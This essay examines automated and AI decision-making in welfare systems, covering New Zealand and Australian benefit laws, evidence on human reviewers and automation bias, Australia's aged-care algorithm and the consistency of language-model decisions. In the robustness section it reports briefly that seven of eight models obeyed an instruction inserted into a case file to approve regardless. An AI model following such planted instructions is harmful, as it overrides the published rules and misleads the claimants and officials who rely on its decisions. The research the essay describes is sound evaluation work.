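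A broad new power lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power" under any provision that the law specifies, according to *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a statement the ministry prepared for Parliament. In the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), Louise Upston, the minister responsible, describes a narrower use, in which automation will handle straightforward decisions that need no discretion, reduce errors and avoidable debts, and give case managers more time with clients. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the ministry also says it won't use generative AI such as ChatGPT.

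A promise about use is easier to withdraw than a limit in a statute, though nothing in the minister's description is unreasonable. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power, and a committee that advises on legislation warned of the power's risks, as the Ministry of Social Development acknowledges. The ministry replies that its standard for automated decisions requires substantial human involvement wherever it can't sufficiently reduce unintended bias. In the same statement, the ministry oddly answered "no" when asked whether the bill creates or amends a power to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests, although it had explained a few pages earlier that automated suspensions may cost people income.

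The opposition Greens objected on grounds close to Binns's. Their spokesperson Ricardo Menéndez March said in a Green Party statement (2026) that a computer "cannot see the unique circumstances or humanity of someone in poverty". The first uses are limited to reviews of two benefits for people who care for other people's children. The ministry approved a system for these reviews from 1 July, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026).

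Australia's law concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Parliament passed it on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026), and it received Royal Assent the next day. It is in force as Act No. 66, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), though many of its changes start later.

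The law lets computer programs make "evaluative determinations". The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which the government issued in July, defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Taken alone, the definition permits what Germany's section 35a forbids. The government's main reason for allowing this is volume. The agency that runs the scheme processes more than 660,000 claims a day, many of them already by computer, and says it couldn't process that many by hand.

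The procedure is much stricter than the definition. Before a program may make such a determination, the agency's chief executive has to publish an instrument that works like a decision tree. It lists circumstances in which the determination must always go a certain way, and each circumstance has to be objective enough for a program to detect. A case that fits none of them goes to a person. In the memorandum's example, a program could approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. The chief executive can replace a program's decision that is not "correct or preferable", and existing rights of review continue.

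A language model that weighed each claimant's circumstances would not fit this description. In practice the Australian scheme resembles Finland's more than its wording suggests. But the chief executive still exercises discretion, once and in advance, for everyone whose case fits the tree. A participant who thinks her case deserved a different answer has to seek a review or ask for a substitute decision.

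The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program's actions are lawful, and people must be told in their notices that a program made the decision. But breaching either duty does not invalidate a decision. The Parliament of Australia memorandum argues that doubt about the validity of thousands of daily decisions would disrupt payments, and notes that people can still go to court. A participant can therefore challenge a wrong decision, but can't have a decision overturned merely because nobody tested the program properly.

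In June, while the bill was before Parliament, the University of Technology Sydney (2026) objected that it would let software decide a person's support needs and access to funding, which call for human judgment. The July text named only four sections for automation at first, three about payments and one about plans. The government says it needs the one about plans to sort supports into groups. The objection therefore mainly concerns sections that could be added later. The minister can add them by an instrument that Parliament may disallow, and the agency is already considering checks of age and residence.

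One July amendment requires the agency to publish its decision trees at least seven days before they take effect. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the Senate's later amendments. None of these concerns automation, but some strengthen the right to a hearing. The agency must now tell a participant why it believes she owes a debt, give her 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money.

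Australia still has no general rules on automated decisions by federal agencies. The government has asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has introduced her own bill to require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports.

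### The man in hospital under these laws

A New Zealander whose medical certificate runs out during a hospital stay is in almost the same position as the man in the example. The ministry gives at least 20 working days' notice where practicable. If he doesn't respond, a program suspends the benefit, and the ministry cancels it after eight weeks without a reply. According to Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026), he can have up to 40 extra working days if he has a good reason and asks before the certificate expires. A man in intensive care can't do that. He will know the real reason for the suspension and can ask for a review, which a person always carries out, but nobody considers his circumstances until after the money has stopped.

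Australia's law explicitly addresses hospital stays in one place. Before the agency may suspend a participant's plan for not responding, it must make at least five attempts to reach him by his preferred means, with three to four months between the first and the last. Attempts during a hospital stay don't count, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The same man could fare worse with a claim for support he had already received. From December 2026, claims must arrive within 90 days, and the Parliament of Australia memorandum uses lateness as an example of something objective enough for a program to judge. A program can count the days, but unless the rules allow for good reasons for being late, it has no grounds to refer the man's claim to a person.

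In Germany, a parallel provision in the Social Code, rather than section 35a, would govern most benefits. It allows automation when no official needs to handle the case individually, and it requires the office to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. In Finland, an official would have to handle a case that needs individual consideration. In France, proof of a hospital stay is health data, so the authority couldn't let an algorithm alone assess it.

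All three would help the man once he had sent the hospital's letter. Before that, the office has only an unanswered form, which contains no health data and gives no sign that the case is unusual. The outcome depends on what the office does when it gets no reply. If it treats the lack of a reply as an answer, the other protections begin only after the man has been harmed.

It could treat silence as a reason to find out more. An official could telephone each of the 1,000 people who didn't reply, or a relative or carer they had named, before stopping any payment. At 40 euros a case, that would cost 40,000 euros, or about 667 euros for each of the 60 people who had a good reason for not replying. An AI agent could make most of the calls for less, without needing the power to stop anyone's benefit.

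## Does a human reviewer make the delegation acceptable?

Governments usually answer worries about delegation by promising that an official will check the software's work. The official is meant to catch mistakes, use discretion where the law allows, and take responsibility for the result. For the man in hospital, that would mean someone who wonders why he hasn't replied, finds out before his payments stop, and has to defend the decision if it was wrong.

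Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems from December 2027. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, a public body that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article expressly requires anyone to count how many mistakes the overseers catch.

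### Can officials tell when the software is wrong?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His first objection is that all of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, while most of the research suggests that they can't.

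Human reviewers accept wrong advice and reject good advice. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed the matches three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to jail defendants whose scores favored release. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

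Expert reviewers can also be misled by wrong AI suggestions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, collected examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and wrong suggestions significantly reduced their accuracy, regardless of their experience. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, and they made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation.

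A reviewer can even leave an agency with more mistakes than it had before. Suppose that software making yes-or-no decisions gets a share $e$ of them wrong. A reviewer corrects a share $s$ of the wrong results and mistakenly overturns a share $f$ of the right ones. The share of wrong decisions after the review is

$$e(1-s)+(1-e)f.$$

If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer catches half of those mistakes but overturns 5% of the correct results, the error rate falls only to 9.5%. If she overturns 6% of the correct results, it rises to 10.4%. Reducing errors is harder for her when the software is more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more correct results she could wrongly overturn.

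Some evidence is more favourable to reviewers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a file in which a prediction of the teacher's performance conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The 605 people in the first experiment followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert.

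The second experiment, with 904 people, confirmed this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this difference by ethnic background. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination.

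These results contradict Green less than they seem to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Someone who trusts both too much would show no automation bias on that measure but would still be a poor check on the software.

The best evidence in favor of human reviewers comes from real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores reports of child neglect, and staff decide which families to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. The staff had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. A reviewer who sees only the data that went into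 the score has much less basis for questioning it.

A language model's mistake may come in a well-argued draft. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested management consultants on a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. But the EDPS warns that reviewers become less vigilant when mistakes are rare, so people may review a better model's work less carefully.

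### Two and a quarter minutes

An official who has to review 200 cases in a 7.5-hour day without a break has 2.25 minutes for each. That is enough time to check that the name on the letter matches the file, but not to telephone a hospital.

Disagreeing with the software usually takes a reviewer longer than agreeing. Suppose she has 200 cases to review in a 450-minute day, and each disagreement takes 15 minutes because she has to write down her reasons and get a supervisor's approval. If she disagrees in ten cases, she has 300 minutes left for the other 190, or about 95 seconds each. Giving every case ten minutes would take between four and five officials instead of one, and much of the saving that justified the software might disappear.

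Managers can discourage disagreement more directly. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. It also reports that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change a category.

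### Australia's aged-care assessors

Australia took this authority away altogether. Its Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for care that helps older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. A rules-based algorithm then sets the level of funding, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The eight levels run from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year. A second algorithm decides how urgently the person needs the money. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* reports that the assessor can't change either result, even if she considers it clinically wrong.

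The government removed the power to override the tool so that thousands of people would get consistent results, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. That is a reasonable aim, given how much American asylum officers differ in their decisions. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, has also said the previous system misallocated 4 billion dollars. But the algorithm is based on experts' estimates of how much support people would need, and no public evidence compares its results with the care they turned out to need. An error of one level can cost a person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year.

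Greg Pugh, a health department official, told a parliamentary committee that the assessor helps the older person understand and plan the available support, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. This is useful, but the assessor is explaining the decision rather than reviewing it. Her judgment still affects the answers she records. If she expects an absurd result, she might describe a patient as slightly frailer than he is, while a colleague might refuse to. Preventing assessors from changing the result may therefore move discretion into the interview, where nobody can measure it.

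Pugh said that about 800 people had asked for an internal review. The department had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%. About 600 were still pending, so that share could change a good deal. The share is also a poor guide to how often the algorithm is wrong. People who want to challenge a result often don't know the reasoning behind their score, and the process can be cumbersome and stressful, according to Hindustan Times.

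On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, over the government's opposition. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understates a person's needs or priority. AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reported that it was expected to fail in the lower house. Rae conceded that people should be able to get a review in extenuating circumstances. He also told parliament that the system contained no artificial intelligence. That may be accurate for a rules-based algorithm, but the result is still automated.

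The Senate went further on 19 August and backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to People with Disability Australia's *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments*. On 16 October the government announced a new route for reviewing some decisions. Ten days later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report in which he called the department's handling of the system unreasonable. He concluded that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He still wanted the law changed to permit overrides. The government promises the results of an independent review in the first half of 2027.

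Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results are clinically sound, so nobody yet knows how often an assessor would be right to overrule it. There is still a strong case for letting assessors overrule it. One family complained to him that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, had been told to wait ten or eleven months. An assessor who has met the woman knows things the form may have missed, like the staff in Allegheny County.

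But the Senate's bill would allow corrections only in the applicant's favour. If the budget is fixed, moving one person up the queue moves others down, possibly including someone just as ill whose assessor was less generous. The department would need to compare how often different assessors use the override, and for whom, or the old inconsistency will return.

### Choosing whom to investigate

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says a member of staff will always decide the selected cases. The model can't stop or reduce a payment. The department credits its targeted reviews with saving £1.7 billion.

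A review is a burden even when it ends well. The claimant has to find documents, answer questions and worry about the rent. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. On that figure, nearly four people with correct payments go through a review for each error found. (The figure seems to describe the programme as a whole, so it can't show whether the new model selects well. If the model raised it to 40%, many honest people would be spared.)

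Even if staff decide every selected case correctly, the selection itself can be unfair. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 claimants, each with errors in 5% of claims. A model selects 10% of the first group and 20% of the second for review, and within each group its choices are no better than chance. Staff then review 950 people with correct claims in the first group and 1,900 in the second. A reviewer who looks at one file at a time would not notice this disparity.

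Staff would also find 50 errors in the first group and 100 in the second. If a developer trained the next model on those totals without adjusting for how many people staff had reviewed in each group, it would predict twice as many errors in the second group. This is a real concern for the DWP because the Administrative Fairness Lab says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

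Selection is therefore a decision, though a less serious one than stopping someone's money. The model provides decision support if an official reads the file and can drop the case before the DWP contacts the claimant. If the score triggers the letter without that review, the DWP has automated the decision to make her prove her claim, and she will already have spent weeks on it when an official closes the case. Officials never see the claims the model passes over, so human review can't find the errors it missed.

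### Who takes the blame?

Green's second objection would apply even if reviewers were good at their job. Promising a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, and it moves blame for the results from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it.

He describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The investigators had been careless. But they had not chosen the system, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96% of the time. Schmitz and Bryson describe "ethics sinks" in which responsibility disappears into a machine, but in this case it fell on the people with the least power over the machine.

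Courts have sometimes accepted the promise of human review too easily. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score that is not allowed to change a sentence has no use, and one that does change sentences needs a better defence than the judge's freedom to ignore it. The court might reply that a score can usefully confirm a judge's view, but a defendant would still have no protection if the score was wrong and the judge found it convincing.

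### How to find out whether a reviewer makes a difference

Nothing else works unless the reviewer has the power to depart from the system's output, enough time to use that power, and a manager who won't punish her for it. Even then, she may share her employer's priorities. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An agency under pressure to save money should expect its own staff to do the same.

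Agencies often track how often reviewers override the software, because the figure is easy to collect. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers might be deferring to it, or it might usually be right. If a system makes ten mistakes in a hundred cases, a reviewer who reverses ten cases at random has the same override rate as one who reverses only the ten mistakes. The rate is most informative when it is near zero and the agency already knows that the software makes mistakes. Green also suggests checking overrides for racial disparities.

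To measure the software's influence, the agency can have officials decide some randomly chosen cases without seeing its output. Suppose they refuse 12% of 500 such claims, while officials who see a risk score refuse 20% of the rest. Because the cases were chosen at random, the score almost certainly caused a gap that large. The comparison doesn't show which group decided better, so experienced officials would have to re-examine a sample from both. Deciding some cases without the software also keeps staff able to do so if the system ever has to be switched off. In ordinary cases, the agency can take the milder step of having officials record their own view before they see the software's answer.

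An agency can also test reviewers by planting mistakes. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells the screener afterwards whether she caught them. A benefits office could add invented claims containing known errors to a reviewer's queue and remove them before any payment. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors, her estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 81%, so the office should pool the results of many reviewers. It should plant correct results too, or the test will reward reviewers who overturn everything. The test covers only mistakes that somebody thought of, so officials who believed in Robodebt's income averaging would never have planted an averaged debt as an error.

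Green wants much of this evidence before a system is used. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for the decision. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy. The agency may rely mainly on the algorithm when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, and too much human involvement could then make the results worse. In intermediate cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. Developers would study whether it does, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency would have to publish its report and get approval from an elected body or through a public consultation before using the system.

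The Parliament Magazine carried a similar proposal while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. The proposal called for randomised trials of human oversight in each high-risk use, and for keeping a system out of use if the overseers couldn't prevent its biases. The Act contains no such requirement.

An agency under time pressure might treat the report Green proposes as a formality, and a city council may struggle to judge the experiments in it. The existing system also harms people while the research goes on, so the comparison has to include officials working without software. Still, the requirement would make those who choose the system responsible for testing their claims about reviewers while they can still change the design. In 2022, Australian assessors tested the aged-care tool in a small trial with actors playing the older people. Green's rule would have required the department to show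 how assessors performed with and without the power to override the tool, and to publish the results before anyone's care depended on it.

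## What does it mean for an AI system to behave consistently?

A trial of the kind Green proposes shows how a system behaved during the trial. The results still apply a year later only if the system behaves the same way, which can mean five things: it gives the same answer on repeated runs, gives the same answer when someone rewords a claim, treats like cases alike, behaves the same over time, or follows the published rule. A system can do some of these and fail at others.

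The invented housing claim shows the differences. The woman has 11,000 euros in her account and the savings limit is 10,000, but 3,000 of her balance belongs to her sister and will pay for a funeral. Suppose an AI agent now decides such claims.

### The same claim, run again

A system is *repeatable* if it gives the same answer whenever it gets exactly the same input. If the agent approves the woman's claim in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that two runs disagree is

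$$2p(1-p).$$

With $p=0.9$, this is $2\times0.9\times0.1$, or 18%. Half of that comes from pairs in which the first run approves and the second refuses, and half from the reverse.

A short test can easily miss the problem. Three runs of this claim all agree 73% of the time, and 20 runs all agree 12% of the time. An average over many claims can hide it too. If 96 claims in 100 each get the same result on every run and the other four are equally likely to go either way, the average disagreement is only 2%, but the office has decided four people's claims at random.

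In 2007 Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge from the bench for settling a custody dispute by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) recall the case in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* because they found that language models can also leave the outcome partly to chance, giving different answers to the same legal question. They took 500 decisions in which American federal appeals judges had split two to one, and had a model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments under changed names. They then asked three leading models of 2024 which side should win, 20 times per question, with all available settings chosen to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 sided with each party at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

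A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. This is to be expected in cases that divided the judges, and most benefit claims are easier. But deciding whether to grant a hardship exception also involves weighing arguments, and a claimant would find the decision letter convincing whichever way the decision went.

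Newer systems can do much better, at least on questions with a settled answer. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,273 questions, asking each question three times. Depending on the model, all three answers agreed on 92.3% to 100% of the questions. The remaining variation may be concentrated in close cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev checked answers against a list of criteria five times. About 3% of its verdicts on one set of answers changed at least once, and in each of those cases it had put the probability close to 50%. If that holds for benefit claims, an office could send claims with unstable verdicts to an official.

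Alternatively, the office could run every claim five times and take the majority decision. That would reduce disagreement on the woman's claim from 18% to about 2%, but it would not reduce disagreement on a claim that the agent approves half the time.

When a model is asked to allocate money, the simplest measure of its repeatability is how much its answers vary between runs. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had models divide up national social budgets, six times for each country. Claude was the steadiest of the four models on Spanish pensions, but the share it gave to German pensions ranged from 15% to 26%, so consistency on one task is weak evidence of consistency on another.

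### Other words, same facts

The woman might write three careful pages or two lines from her phone. If both contain the same relevant facts, the agent should give the same answer. To test this *robustness*, an office can prepare pairs of claims that differ only in wording or in a legally irrelevant detail, and count how often the answer changes within a pair. It then has to subtract how often the answer would change if it ran the same version twice.

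In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) built a test like this from nine invented decisions on loans, grade appeals and emergency care. In one, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires 680. Some versions add a moving story about losing a home, and others add an equally long neutral passage, on a topic such as a botanical garden. Across eight models and more than 14,000 responses, the stories changed the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Answers flipped in 2.9% of matched pairs, about equally in both directions, which suggests ordinary run-to-run variation.

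A program that refused everyone would also pass that test. Chun and Elkins therefore changed the facts as well, for example by raising the credit score to 700, and checked whether the decision changed as it should. It did in 82.2% of cases overall. The rate was far higher for the loan and medical decisions, but it was 44.1% and 55.3% in two grade appeals that depended on a student's documents. When the researchers inserted an instruction to approve regardless, seven of the eight models complied.

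Ignoring a hardship story is correct only if the law makes hardship irrelevant. Under the housing rule, hardship is a ground for an exception, so an agent that dismissed the funeral as irrelevant emotional detail would be robust but would apply the rule incorrectly.

Writing style can also reveal who is writing. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. Some questions gave all the relevant facts about a person and asked whether they qualified for an American benefit. Two openly available models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified than to tell men, although sex made no difference to eligibility.

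The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Chun and Elkins gave the models written rules with clear thresholds, while Kearney and colleagues relied on what the models had learned about each benefit in training. Kearney and colleagues also measured the probability of a "yes", which can reveal shifts too small to change most answers. Some people in the conversations may have stated their sex explicitly, so style may not explain the whole difference. The lesson for a benefits office is to give the model the rule and test it on letters from real claimants, because invented letters may all sound alike.

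### Like cases and the published rule

Treating like cases alike concerns different people. If a man has 11,000 euros, and 3,000 of it belongs to his brother and will pay for an operation, he should probably get the same answer as the woman. But no two real cases match exactly, so somebody has to decide which differences count. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) describes a method the US Government Accountability Office has used to estimate how one representative applicant would fare before two different immigration judges. With software, an office can build matched cases and compare the outcomes directly.

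A system can make the same choice each time it sees a case and still be inconsistent across cases. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave eight models ten pairs of homeless households and asked which household in each pair should get scarce long-term housing. Over ten runs, the models mostly made the same choice for a given pair. But when they saw only the households' details, they followed no steady principle across the pairs, favouring the needier household in some and the one more likely to stay housed in others. Lay people had behaved in much the same way in an earlier experiment.

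The researchers also had two much smaller models rank real households in St. Louis, and did each ranking twice. They compared the lists using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For 698 families, the correlation between a model's two lists was 0.13 for one model and 0.28 for the other, so a family's place in the queue depended heavily on which run the office used. Neither model's lists came close to the city's official vulnerability scores. Part of the difference between runs may come from the method, which compared only a random sample of pairs. The models were small because the confidential files had to stay on local computers.

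*Conformity* means that decisions agree with the published rule. To measure it, lawyers or experienced officials work out the correct answers to a set of cases, and the office counts how often the system's decisions match those answers. The method works well for a precise rule, such as a savings limit, but badly for a vague standard.

Poland, for example, grants certain disability benefits to people who can't meet their "basic life needs" without help. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, gave invented case files to seven recent models, 18 physicians and 17 psychologists. Neither the order of the information nor a photograph of an unhappy face had a significant effect on the decisions. But for models and experts alike, ratings of how well a person functioned had no significant link with who got the support.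 (The samples were small, so a weak link may have gone undetected.)

On average, the physicians granted support in 3.7 of ten cases and the psychologists in 5.4, although both groups rated the patients' functioning similarly. In interviews, most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean things like eating and washing, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. The models mostly agreed with the physicians and granted support about as often. An auditor who used the physicians' answers as the standard would therefore give the models a better score than one who used the psychologists'.

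### Where inconsistency comes from

Part of the variation between runs comes from the partly random choice of words, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random that choice is. In a simplified case with two possible answers, if the model's score for "approve" exceeds its score for "refuse" by $d$, the probability of approval at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}.$$

If a program picks the higher-scoring of two answers 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, it does so about 99% of the time at 0.5 and always at 0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models refuse harmful requests, and found that the rate at which one small model's answers flipped rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1.

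The 5.1% at zero is surprising because no random choice remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why answers still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles many requests together and splits up its sums differently depending on how many there are. The answer to the woman's claim can therefore depend on how many other people's requests the server is handling.

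The company asked a large model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 words or parts of words. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a count of distinct texts overstates the disagreement that matters. But each word affects the next, and in a close case a small early difference could lead to a different decision.

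After engineers made the order of addition independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system ran more slowly. In the company's test, a batch of work that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with its own version. The slowdown seems acceptable for decisions about people's income, though an agency that rents a model can use this method only if the supplier offers it.

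An agency can also cause inconsistency by rewriting the agent's instructions, adding a guidance document or changing the order in which the agent reads the file. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that minor choices, such as the phrasing of the instructions or the choice of model, moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points when models labelled business texts. An official who tidies up a paragraph of instructions may change who gets housing support without realising it.

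Suppliers also change the model by releasing new versions. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Žatuchin (2026) points out that they can also alter the safety filters, or how they distribute requests between computers, without changing the version name. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, adds that a system built to save money may fall back on a weaker model without alerting anyone. Even the researchers who tested Jev as a judge requested its "latest" version and didn't record which version answered in their main runs, though a separate check that day found only one. A benefits office that did the same could not tell which version had refused each applicant.

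A system's error rate can rise when the mix of applicants changes, even if the system would still decide every old case the same way. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1% of employees and 10% of self-employed people. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, it wrongly refuses 1.9% of all applicants. If layoffs then push many people into freelance work and the self-employed share rises to 40%, it wrongly refuses 4.6%.

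Finally, a developer may retrain a model on its own past decisions. This can reinforce a mistake, much like training on an office's choice of whom to review. If the system wrongly refuses a freelancer and she doesn't appeal, the next version learns from her file that people like her don't qualify. Each version can look accurate when the agency checks it against the records, because the records contain the same mistake.

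Rule-based software is normally unaffected by random word choice, other people's requests or feedback from its own decisions, but the other causes of inconsistency still apply. Programmers edit the rules, suppliers update the software, and a register that supplies its data may start recording income differently. The applicants also change, so a rule written for people with one employer may fit fewer of them each year.

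### Wrong in the same way every time

Consistency matters because people with the same claim have an equal right to the same answer. It also lets them plan. If the housing office has left relatives' money out of its calculations for years, the woman may reasonably agree to look after her sister's 3,000 euros. An agent that began counting it in May would penalise her for relying on what the office had always done. English courts sometimes hold an authority to a settled practice for this reason.

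But none of this makes the practice correct. In the medical benchmark, the model Luna Decisions gave the same answer in all three runs to every question it could process. It was right about 89% of the time, so it repeated the same wrong answers in each run. Robodebt's averaging was just as repeatable, and it also produced errors.

A benefits system that is wrong 10% of the time could make its mistakes at random or always make them about freelancers. Random mistakes wrong different people each time, and some of those people would succeed if they applied again. The system whose mistakes are all about freelancers is perfectly repeatable, but a freelancer would get the same wrong refusal however often she applied, until somebody noticed the pattern.

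A simple count of changes can also penalise improvement. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), researchers tested models on questions about contracts. When the researchers rearranged the request, one small model changed 15 of its 90 answers. Nine of the changes corrected an error, three introduced one, and three replaced one wrong answer with another. The researchers therefore recommend counting answers that stay correct separately from answers that stay the same.

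### Changes that somebody authorised

Sometimes a system's answers have to change. If parliament raises the savings limit to 12,000 euros from 1 July, the agent should refuse the woman on 30 June and approve her the next day, leaving aside the sister's money and the hardship exception. If the office runs a fixed collection of cases, called a reference set, through the system at intervals, it would see some answers change in July, and should worry if none did. Answers should also change after a court finds an error. The office should judge a change by whether somebody authorised, explained and recorded it.

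Authorisation for a change has to come from a person or body with the legal power to set the rule, and it can't exceed that power. A change that contradicts the statute is still a fault even if a minister approves it. The explanation should name the new law or the error that led to the change. The record should show when the change took effect, which model, instructions and documents the agent used before and after, and which decisions each version made.

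This test also covers changes that seem to be improvements. Suppose the supplier replaces the model in May, and the agent stops counting the sister's money, as the law requires, so the woman gets her support. Nobody at the office knows about the change, so nobody reopens April's refusals, and the next update may bring the mistake back. If the office had found the error itself, it could have corrected the instructions, written to the people it had refused and added a funeral case to its reference set.

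Even a random decision can pass the test if it is made under openly adopted rules, as when some schools allocate places by lottery or tax offices select some returns for inspection at random. An AI agent that approves the same claim in 90% of runs also decides partly by chance, but no legislature voted for this and the refusal letter doesn't mention it.

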